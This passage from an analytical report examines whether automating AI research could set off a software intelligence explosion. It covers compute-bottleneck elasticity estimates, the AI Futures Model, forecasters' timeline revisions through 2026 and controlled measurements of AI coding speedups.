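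The other variant starts before full automation. AI speeds up software progress by 10% at first, and this speedup grows linearly over five years to its full value, again between 2x and 32x. Because the simulation begins earlier, Davidson and Houlden no longer reduce r to account for progress made before full automation, which raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7. They also move the limits three years further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%, much as before, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%.

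Davidson attributes the increase to the more generous values. With the original values, he said, a gradual start would make the explosion slower, because earlier AI uses up some of the easy improvements. The variant's formula is also generous because it lets better software add fully to research labour from the first day, when humans would still be doing most of the work.

This is the only one of Forethought's simulations that passes through 1.5x. If AI's contribution rises to 8x over the five years, it passes 1.5x after about three months and 3x after a year and a quarter, more than three years before full automation. If it rises to 32x, it passes 10x within a year and a half. The simulation assumes a straight-line increase, which probably brings these speedups too early. By Amdahl's law, the last tasks to be automated contribute the most, so the speedup should stay low for longer and then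 rise steeply near full automation.

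## Estimates of how far experiment compute limits a speedup

Forethought assumes in its simulations that enough AI labour can always make up for scarce computing power. If AI labour can replace experiments only up to a point, software progress has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers a company runs. Published estimates of that maximum range from no speedup to no limit. The speedups below apply to software progress on a fixed stock of chips.

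### Where the ceiling comes from

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a company swaps one input for another when their relative prices change. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If the company responds by using 20% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 2. If it uses only 5% more, the elasticity is about 0.5. When the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but when it is below 1, scarce compute eventually limits research output however much labour is added.

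Economists usually write this as:

pace of software progress = (w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C and L are experiment compute and research labour, each measured as a multiple of its present level, and w is the weight on compute. The substitution parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/elasticity, so it is negative when the elasticity is below 1.

If C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, so the pace of research approaches w^(1/ρ). When labour and compute have equal weight, this limit equals 2^(1/|ρ|). For example, if ρ is −0.5, unlimited labour speeds up research by 2², or 4x.

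The table gives the speedup ceiling for several values of ρ and the speedup with 900 times the present labour, as in Forethought's version of full research automation.

| ρ | Elasticity | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Pace with 900 times the labour | r at that point, as a share of its present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | 30x | 100% |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | About 100x | 13x | 53% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32x | 10x | 41% |
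| −0.3 | 0.77 | 10x | 6.7x | 23% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7x | 4.8x | 12% |
| −0.63 | 0.61 | 3x | 2.9x | 3% |
| −1.7 | 0.37 | 1.5x | 1.5x | Under 1% |

The returns to software research (r) are proportional to the labour exponent, so they fall as labour becomes plentiful and the exponent shrinks. With ρ at −0.2, full automation would still bring a 10x speedup, but an r of 1.2 would drop to about 0.5, and progress would then slow.

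Scarce compute hardly changes the labour needed for a 1.5x speedup, which is between 2.3 and 2.6 times the present amount for any ρ from 0 to −0.63. A 3x speedup takes 9 times the present labour when ρ is 0, 12 times when ρ is −0.2 and 22 times when ρ is −0.4. A 10x speedup takes 100 times the present labour when ρ is 0 and about 800 times when ρ is −0.2, and no amount of labour is enough when ρ is below −0.3.

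These figures don't account for duplicated effort. Forethought adjusts for it with an exponent of 0.6, which would lower a 100x ceiling to 16x and a 10x ceiling to 4x. Giving compute two thirds of the weight instead of half also lowers the ceiling, to 15x at ρ = −0.15, and makes a 10x speedup impossible for any ρ below about −0.18.

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With equal weights, those values imply a speedup ceiling between about 2x and 100x.

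### Two answers from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company does its research as cheaply as it can, and inferred the elasticity from how much more compute per employee a company uses when wages rise relative to the price of computing.

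Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If raw compute is the input that matters, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). The speedup from adding labour would then have no ceiling, and 900 times the labour would speed up research by about 300x if labour and compute had equal weights.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew faster than computing prices fell, so each experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute instead of replacing experiments with people. This assumption gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity,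 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Each result held up in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind, which has the most reliable wage data. However, calculating compute prices another way lowered the 2.58 estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on the speedup, though in this case one well above 100x.

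The near-frontier estimate has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input they wanted to study, so the result mostly reflects how headcount moved with prices. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. The 2.58 estimate uses better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

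When the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's equations allow a software intelligence explosion only if improvements get easier to find as software advances, which they consider implausible. In a later comment, Whitfill agreed that the elasticity may change over time. If it fell below 1 partway through, an explosion could start and then fizzle. According to *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, most participants in the debate think ρ is negative but disagree about how far below zero it is.

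### The sceptical case

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the best-known case for a low limit on the speedup in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but argue that research also needs data from experiments. They note that AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress of the software fields they compare, each at about 3- to 4-fold a year. They also point out that programming libraries and laboratory equipment have automated much of researchers' work over the decades without dramatically speeding up research.

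They use one study's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They say that an elasticity this low would end a software-driven acceleration before software became ten times as efficient. They do not show the calculation, but their claim is consistent with the equation unless r starts high. At 0.7 the ceiling is about 5x, and tenfold growth in AI labour cuts r nearly in half, so r would fall below 1 if it started below about 1.8. A 900-fold increase would cut r by nine tenths.

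Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is poor and that they can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. They also expect new algorithms to become steeply harder to find, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a forum summary of their argument.

Anson Ho and Whitfill reach a similar conclusion about acceleration without assuming any ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, they look at OpenAI in the years after ChatGPT's release. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field improved about 3-fold. They guess that compute makes up two thirds of research spending and give it the same share of the weight in total research input. That input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, which makes r about 0.95 when labour and compute grow together.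 If compute is frozen, only labour's one-third weight counts, and r drops to about 0.3. The same adjustment brings all their other estimates of r below 1.

Davidson and Houlden lowered r by a quarter to allow for frozen compute, which gave a median of 1.2. Lowering it by two thirds would have given a median of about 0.5, which implies that progress slows down instead of accelerating.

An r of 0.5 would still allow a large speedup at the moment of full automation, but the speedup would then fade. If labour has a third of the weight, multiplying it by 900 gives a speedup of just under 10x, or about 4x after allowing for duplicated effort.

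### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson replies in the Forethought note that estimates from other industries are a poor guide to AI research. They often come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because firms develop methods that suit the inputs they have, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

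His most important reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software would increase both inputs to research, so the supply of experiments would no longer be fixed.

This works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the company's compute. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that it could predict some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will perform at scale is easier than discovering a method that works only at scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports that his team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithms that helped most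 at scale were roughly those that took the most compute to find and validate.

Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed. It has not, which is some evidence against sceptics who expect experiment compute to limit a speedup.

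A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* adds that compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while labour has varied by three or four. The equation treats the two inputs alike, so a low limit on the gains from labour implies a low limit on the gains from compute. With ρ at −0.4, a forecaster in 2012 would have concluded that unlimited compute could make the researchers of the day at most 6 times as fast. That seems too low, but the number of researchers has also grown, so nobody has observed the effect of compute alone.

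Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32x or more. He relies mainly on conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning about what abundant labour could do, which convinced him that a ceiling below 10x is implausible. Because he infers ρ from the ceiling, his range for ρ is not independent evidence that the ceiling is high.

Davidson also argues that within this range compute bottlenecks make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but this understates their effect on speedups of 3x or 10x. At 900 times the labour, a ρ of −0.2 reduces a 30x speedup to 10x and cuts r by more than half, unless experiments that need less compute make up the loss. Davidson thinks the ρ of 0 in Forethought's simulations is probably a little too high. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute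 100,000-fold in under a year.

### Amdahl's law and better experiments

Steve Newman objects to AI 2027's multipliers on other grounds in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (2025), arguing that AI research involves much more than designing and running experiments. People also clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. If AI doesn't speed up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast. Newman calls a forecast of a 2,000x speedup "pricing to perfection".

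AI 2027's forecast already contained a reply, which Newman quotes. It describes an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no faster at implementing them, at a company where implementation takes half of researchers' time. The total speedup can exceed the 2x limit that Amdahl's law seems to impose if the AI chooses much better experiments, because each one then yields more progress.

The arithmetic is right, because Amdahl's law describes how quickly people finish a fixed list of tasks, and choosing better experiments shortens the list. If choosing experiments took no time in this example, a 3x speedup would require each experiment to yield 1.5 times as much progress, and a 10x speedup would require 5 times as much. The reply assumes that such experiments exist and that AI can find them without more chips, which is what the dispute over ρ is about. The reply is also of little use for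 early automation. Newman expects AI to learn to implement experiments well before it learns to choose them, and a superhuman coder (SC) need not be good at choosing them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, instead replied to Newman that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must by definition do the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast, so no slow human task remains to hold it back. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the objection for AI that has already reached a milestone. He might instead expect the milestones to take longer to reach, because their definitions are so demanding. He still doubts that AI could achieve such speedups with nearly fixed supplies of compute, human expertise and data from outside AI systems. Lifland clarified that AI 2027's multiplier leaves out data collection, so a shortage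 of new data could hold back AI without lowering the multiplier.

Greenblatt agrees that compute could be a serious limit. He asks Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast. He expects pure mathematics, which needs almost no compute, would then advance more than 1,000 times as fast, even though mathematicians also do many different things. If he is right, any much lower limit on AI research has to come from compute, not from the variety of research tasks.

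Greenblatt's optimism depends on research taste. He guesses that the best employee at an AI company gets 10 times as much out of the same compute as the median employee. By that estimate, an AI whose lead over the best employee was twice the gap between the best and the median would get 100 times as much out of the compute as the best employee. AI 2027's survey of eight researchers implies a gain of only about 10x for the same lead, but Greenblatt still thinks AI 2027's multipliers are too high.

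### A company with fewer, slower researchers

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies to try to judge the effect of labour. Each company has the same total compute, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
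| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The 50 years stand for AIs that think 50 times as fast as people for one year. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's achievements. The automated company has at least as big an advantage over the normal one, so he estimates a speedup of 10x or more. To allow for duplicated effort, the automated company has 50 times as many staff as the normal one, while the normal one has only 5 times as many as the slow one.

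A large loss from removing labour does not guarantee a large gain from adding it. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, cutting labour 50-fold makes research 14 times slower, but raising it 50-fold makes research only 3.5 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this problem and compare it to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the harvest but extra water adds little. They doubt that AI research is now at such a point, because compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 while progress continued. They also imagine aliens as slow as the slow company's staff, who could use the same argument to deny that researchers as fast as humans would achieve much more than the aliens do.

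One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the slow company has 625,000 chips for each researcher, a ratio for which nobody has designed research methods. A company that had always worked this way would have automated more of its experiments and lost less from its lack of staff, so the comparison probably overstates how much labour matters.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2, because those were too weak to learn to reason. Greenblatt suggested that the automated company could aim for a smaller final model, so that its experiments came close to full scale. That might mean training with a thousandth of the compute, a loss he equates with a little over four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The company would make up that loss in about five months at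 a steady 10x speedup. At 3x it would need nearly a year and a half, and a rival that kept scaling up might well stay ahead during that time.

### Testing the limit directly

Theoretical work from 2026 treats the limit as an open question. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of experiment compute among the things that could weaken AI's feedback on its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, but does not model this.

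Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that further analysis of existing data will add little. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, a low limit on the speedup would be hard to defend. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that help in small training runs still help in large ones. A test at the scale of the largest models would take as much compute as training one, so very few organisations could run it.

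## The AI Futures Model: a simulation fitted to observed trends

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model with the *AI Futures Model*, a simulation that treats scarce experiments as a limit on research. AI 2027 assigned a speedup to each milestone by judgement, while the new model calculates it from how much coding AI can do, how good its research taste is and how much compute is available for experiments. Automating coding alone now produces a much smaller speedup. At the model's middle settings, an automated coder (AC) makes software progress a little less than twice as fast, compared with the 5x that AI 2027 gave a superhuman coder (SC).

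### The three stages

The simulation follows one leading company. The forecasters set the growth of its staff and computing power in advance, and the simulation calculates the rest from its equations. As in Davidson's model, effective compute and automation raise each other.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could use 5% of the company's compute to match what today's entire coding staff would produce without AI.

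In the second stage, AI acquires research taste until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which chooses and interprets experiments as well as the company's best researcher. The new model drops AI 2027's requirements for speed and number of copies, so its SAR is weaker than AI 2027's.

In the third stage humans contribute nothing, and AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Some simulations go from SAR to superintelligence in months. In others the feedback fades, and the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence. The model also tracks an intermediate milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

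### From coding uplift to research speedup

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, and it eventually reaches 100%, unlike in Kwa's model. The company divides its human coders and AI agents among the tasks, and extra work on one task does little to make up for missing work on another. Total coding labour is the combined work on all tasks, and coding uplift is that total divided by what the human coders would supply alone.

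Coding labour then enters research through two equations:

pace of software progress = a × T × X × S^(−β)

X = (w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × (√L)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

T is the average research taste of the company's researchers, human and AI. X is the rate at which the company runs experiments, L is coding labour, and C is experiment compute, which has diminishing returns. S is the level of software, as before. The square root accounts for duplicated effort among coders working in parallel.

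The default ρ is −0.155, which is within the range Davidson considers likely. Because ρ is negative, the speedup from coding has a ceiling. The forecasters' 90% interval for that ceiling runs from 2x to about 200x, with a midpoint near 20x. The table shows the equations' results if compute and research taste stay fixed.

| Coding uplift | After the square root | Speedup of software progress, with a 20x ceiling | With ceilings of 2x and 200x |
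|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.1x | 1.03x and 1.2x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 1.5x | 1.1x and 1.9x |
| 20x | 4.5x | 1.7x | 1.15x and 2.2x |
| 32x | 5.7x | 1.8x | 1.2x and 2.5x |
| 100x | 10x | 2.1x | 1.2x and 3.3x |

An automated coder (AC) corresponds to a coding uplift of 20x to 32x, so coding automation speeds up software progress by more than 1.5x but less than 3x. Reaching 3x through coding alone would take more than 1,000 times the coding labour, and would be impossible with the lowest ceiling.

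Because of the square root, someone who codes twice as fast does as much for research as four coders working in parallel. The effect of a reported uplift therefore depends on whether it refers to labour or to speed. If engineers who report a 4x uplift mean that they work four times as fast, the model should count it as 16 times the labour. Software progress would then be about 1.6x as fast, compared with 1.3x if they mean four times the labour.

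Most of the remaining speedup comes from taste. In the December settings, the best researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. AI takes over only from researchers whose taste is worse than its own, so average taste rises slowly at first. An AI with the median researcher's taste raises the average by about 12%, while a SAR makes it about 3.4 times as high because everyone then relies on the AI's taste.

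Combining taste with coding gives a rough position for each multiple at the same middle settings:

| Speedup of software progress | Coding uplift | AI research taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 10x | No help needed |
| 3x | 100x | About the 80th percentile of the company's researchers |
| 10x | 1,000x | Equal to the best researcher |

Other combinations would also work, since better taste can replace some coding labour. Still, software progress fairly clearly reaches 1.5x before the AC, 3x between the AC and the SAR, and 10x around the time of the SAR or somewhat later. In AI 2027, a company passed 3x before it had automated coding and 10x well before it had a SAR.

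### Why an early speedup counts for less

AI 2027's timelines model contained an unintended assumption that if AI doubled the pace of research and kept it doubled, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which the new model includes.

In Lifland's median case β is 0.315, so making software 9 times as efficient makes further progress twice as hard. A lasting 2x speedup therefore doubles the growth rate only at first. Progress gets harder as software moves ahead of where it would have been without AI, so the growth rate gradually falls, returning to normal once software is 9 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If software efficiency would have tripled each year without AI, the lead stops growing at two years.

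By the same calculation, a lasting 1.5x speedup eventually produces a lead of about 14 months, a 3x speedup a lead of a little over three years, and a 10x speedup a lead of between six and seven years. Progress stays fast only if the speedup keeps rising.

This correction was one of several that pushed the forecast later. AI Futures Project compared the old and new models at Lifland's median settings and found that the forecast arrival of an SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

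| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how quickly AI's time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Less effect from AI before the SC | 2 years |
| Slower growth of the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year delay comes from diminishing returns and lower speedups on the way to the SC. About half of the reduction in those speedups came from fixing the interpolation error in AI 2027. The rest came from replacing the interpolation, which was optimistic even when it worked as intended, with speedups that the model calculates. This comparison uses the old model with time horizons that grow faster than exponentially. With exponential growth, the old model gave September 2028, and the total delay is 3.25 years.

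The forecasters say that these modelling changes moved their views more than any new evidence did, which shows how much the earlier forecast depended on unchecked choices. Lifland set his own median for an AC at mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the model's, partly to allow for mistakes he had not yet found.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The December version predicted when the AC would arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of AI's time horizon on coding tasks. Nobody knows what time horizon an AC would need, or whether the trend will become faster than exponential. With Kokotajlo's settings, assuming exponential rather than faster-than-exponential growth delayed the AC's predicted arrival by five years, to 2034.

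In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to locate the AC (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift.

The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1x means no help. Kokotajlo's medians for its three inputs are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an AC arriving at an uplift of 20x. He based the present uplift on a controlled study, surveys of Anthropic's staff and a colleague's private estimate.

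With those medians, the uplift t months after mid-August 2026 is:

coding uplift = 1 + 2^(t/5)

With the uplift minus 1 doubling every five months, the uplift goes from 1.5x in March 2026 to 2x in August 2026 and 3x in January 2027. Going from 2x to 10x means raising the uplift minus 1 from 1 to 9, which takes 3.2 doublings, or about 16 months. If AC arrives when the uplift reaches 20x, that takes 4.2 doublings from August 2026, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. In the full model, the median uplift at AC is 32x, which would take about 25 months at the same rate. Kokotajlo uses 20x because the full model leaves out the possibility of using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

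These multiples all describe coding. If the 10x in December 2027 refers to labour, software progress would be only about 1.5x as fast.

The starting uplift, in August 2026, is uncertain, but exponential growth limits how much that matters. The table varies this uplift and keeps the doubling time at five months. The low figure is the top of the range in METR's controlled study, and the high figure is the average answer in Anthropic's April 2026 survey.

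| Coding uplift reached | If August's uplift was 1.2x | If it was 2x | If it was 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | March 2027 | March 2026 | July 2025 |
| 3x | January 2028 | January 2027 | May 2026 |
| 10x | November 2028 | December 2027 | April 2027 |
| 20x (AC) | May 2029 | May 2028 | September 2027 |

The doubling time matters about as much. Kokotajlo's forecast of May 2028 for the AC assumes five months, which he chose partly because Lifland and another researcher he respects thought growth was slower than Anthropic's surveys suggest. The surveys point to 3.5 months, after a correction for the release of an unusually capable model. That would move his AC forecast forward to November 2027, while a doubling time of eight months would push it back to mid-2029.

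A reader of the AI Futures Project's update reasonably questioned whether any uplift could show that a company no longer needs its coders. By Amdahl's law, humans could still be doing a twentieth of the work at an uplift of 20x, and that twentieth could be the hardest part to automate. The full model avoids this problem only by assuming that automation reaches 100% soon enough. The simple extrapolation is therefore more convincing as a forecast of 3x or 10x uplift than of the Automated Coder (AC).

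The forecasters combined the three methods, then adjusted the results for what the model leaves out. Their medians for an AC moved earlier during 2026, as the August figures and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) show.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | No forecast |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
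| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Most of the shift in April came from time horizons growing faster than expected early in the year and coding agents becoming much more useful. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is only modest evidence, because he chose the settings for each method himself. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit they may have leaned towards settings that confirmed their existing views.

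Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also found, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. If progress continued at 75% of the predicted pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027. The estimated speedup of software research was the measure furthest behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up that research when the scenario began.

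### Feedback from research taste

Once AI does all the research, extra coding labour adds less and less because the supply of experiments limits progress. The model's fastest takeoffs therefore come from improvements in taste, or skill at choosing experiments. Better software improves AI's taste, which leads to better experiments that improve the software further. The forecasters call it a "taste-only singularity" when this loop speeds itself up without more compute or better coding.

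Whether that happens depends on how quickly AI's research taste becomes more valuable and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. In Lifland's median case in December 2025, each doubling of effective compute made AI's research taste about 19% more valuable but made the next improvement about 24% harder to find. Because difficulty grows slightly faster, each doubling of software takes about 5% longer than the one before. The research speedup doubles after about four doublings of software, so each doubling of the speedup takes 20% longer than the last.

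In this case, software progress slows by about a sixth while the speedup rises from 10x to 20x. The speedup is measured against unaided humans, whose progress would slow even more as the problems got harder. A rising speedup therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress is accelerating.

Lifland's median is close enough to the threshold that small changes in the settings can move it across. The loop sped itself up in 38% of his simulations. In 17% of them, it did so at least as sharply as in AI 2027, where each doubling of the speedup took about two thirds as long as the one before. Among simulations that reached an SC in 2027, the share with at least that sharp an acceleration was higher, at 35%, because settings that make automation powerful early tend to keep it powerful later.

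Dividing the rate at which research taste improves by the rate at which research gets harder gives a number comparable to r, the returns to software research. Lifland's median is about 0.8, while Forethought's is 1.2. The AI Futures forecasters think it is unnatural to use extra parallel workers as the unit, as Forethought does. They estimate taste directly, from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other tasks.

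In August, Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly taste improves and of how far the best researcher is ahead of the median one, after seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research, a group that tests research taste in AI. If his other December settings still hold, each doubling of the speedup now takes about 7% longer than the last, down from 20%. With Kokotajlo's higher taste estimates, the same calculation makes each doubling about 11% shorter than the last, and with Halstead's, about 8% shorter. Moderate disagreement about the evidence is therefore enough to put the three forecasters on different sides of the threshold between lengthening and shortening doublings.

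The August version also simulates the training of new models. Previously, an improved algorithm made AI more capable immediately. Now the company must first train a model with it, which slows takeoff and makes the very fastest cases less likely. Forethought found that retraining barely changed its results, but it assumed that companies would shorten their training runs as software improved.

Takeoff can still be fast when the loop is weak, because the company keeps buying chips. In Lifland's December simulations, 26% went from an AC to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing, and the chance that companies will turn to research that needs less compute.

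### The surprise of November 2026

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. That is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

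This 1.7x covers both compute and software. If the two contribute equally and AI's effect comes entirely through software, software progress must be running at about 2.4x. METR would not be surprised by a total pace anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. With the same 80% share for AI, that range implies software progress of about 1.5x to 4.2x. The central figure of 2.4x is between this report's 1.5x and 3x multiples, and 3x is well within the range.

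At the December model's middle settings, a 2.4x speedup requires about 100 times the coding labour and AI with the research taste of a median researcher. Under Kokotajlo's December settings, AI reached that combination in May 2030. But in August he had put coding uplift at only 2x, which would speed up software progress by little more than 10%. Even the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported gives only 1.6x when treated as an increase in coding speed. Either AI helps research in ways that coding uplift doesn't measure, or coding has too little weight in the model, or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues tried several changes to the model but reached no firm conclusion about where it had gone wrong.

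They nevertheless changed their forecasts substantially. All of them now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecasts draw on several methods.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
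| Extending the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Running the full model and keeping only simulations that match 1.7x | February 2027 |

The full model's date is the earliest and the most fragile. It comes from simulations with unusually aggressive settings, which the forecasters had considered very unlikely three months earlier. If METR's figure is too high, the forecasters have selected the wrong simulations. The date also moves later when they keep only simulations that had also reached 1.2x in May 2026, because the speedup in those simulations has risen less steeply since then. The straight-line extrapolation is more persuasive because it assumes no further acceleration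 and still gives a SAR in 2027. But it too assumes that AI's research taste is already improving at the rate METR's estimate implies.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later argued that forecasters were revising their views too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he suggests that extra experiment compute is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but a company can use more compute for experiments without training larger models.

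In the model's equations, at the middle settings, doubling experiment compute makes software progress about 1.3 times as fast. To explain a 2.4x speedup without any help from AI, Anthropic would have needed about nine times as much experiment compute as its earlier growth would have provided. That much seems unlikely, but a smaller increase could still reduce AI's share. If AI accounted for half of a doubling in overall progress instead of four fifths, it would have sped up overall progress by 1.5x and software progress by 2x.

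Tadepalli also distinguishes reaching a SAR from what happens afterwards. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, which is little evidence of whether a SAR would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every other field. Such AI may need data that only slow work outside the AI company can provide. The model converts skill at AI research into general ability only roughly, as its creators acknowledge, so their forecast for TED-AI is less well supported than their forecast for a SAR.

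## Speedups reported and measured by late 2026

By November 2026, AI had probably made coding at the leading AI companies more than 1.5x as fast, and Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about 4x. Estimates for research as a whole are lower, and they conflict. METR's November estimate for Anthropic implies a speedup of about 2.4x in software progress, while Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its own research in October. None of the averages or company-wide estimates is close to 10x.

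### A controlled experiment on coding

The most careful measurements are of open-source developers, not AI company staff. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, a coding speedup of about 0.84x. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

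The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less, or speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x. The confidence intervals run from 0.9x to 1.6x for the returning developers and 0.9x to 1.2x for the new ones, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the true speedup was larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without, so the experiment missed some tasks with a 10x speedup. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

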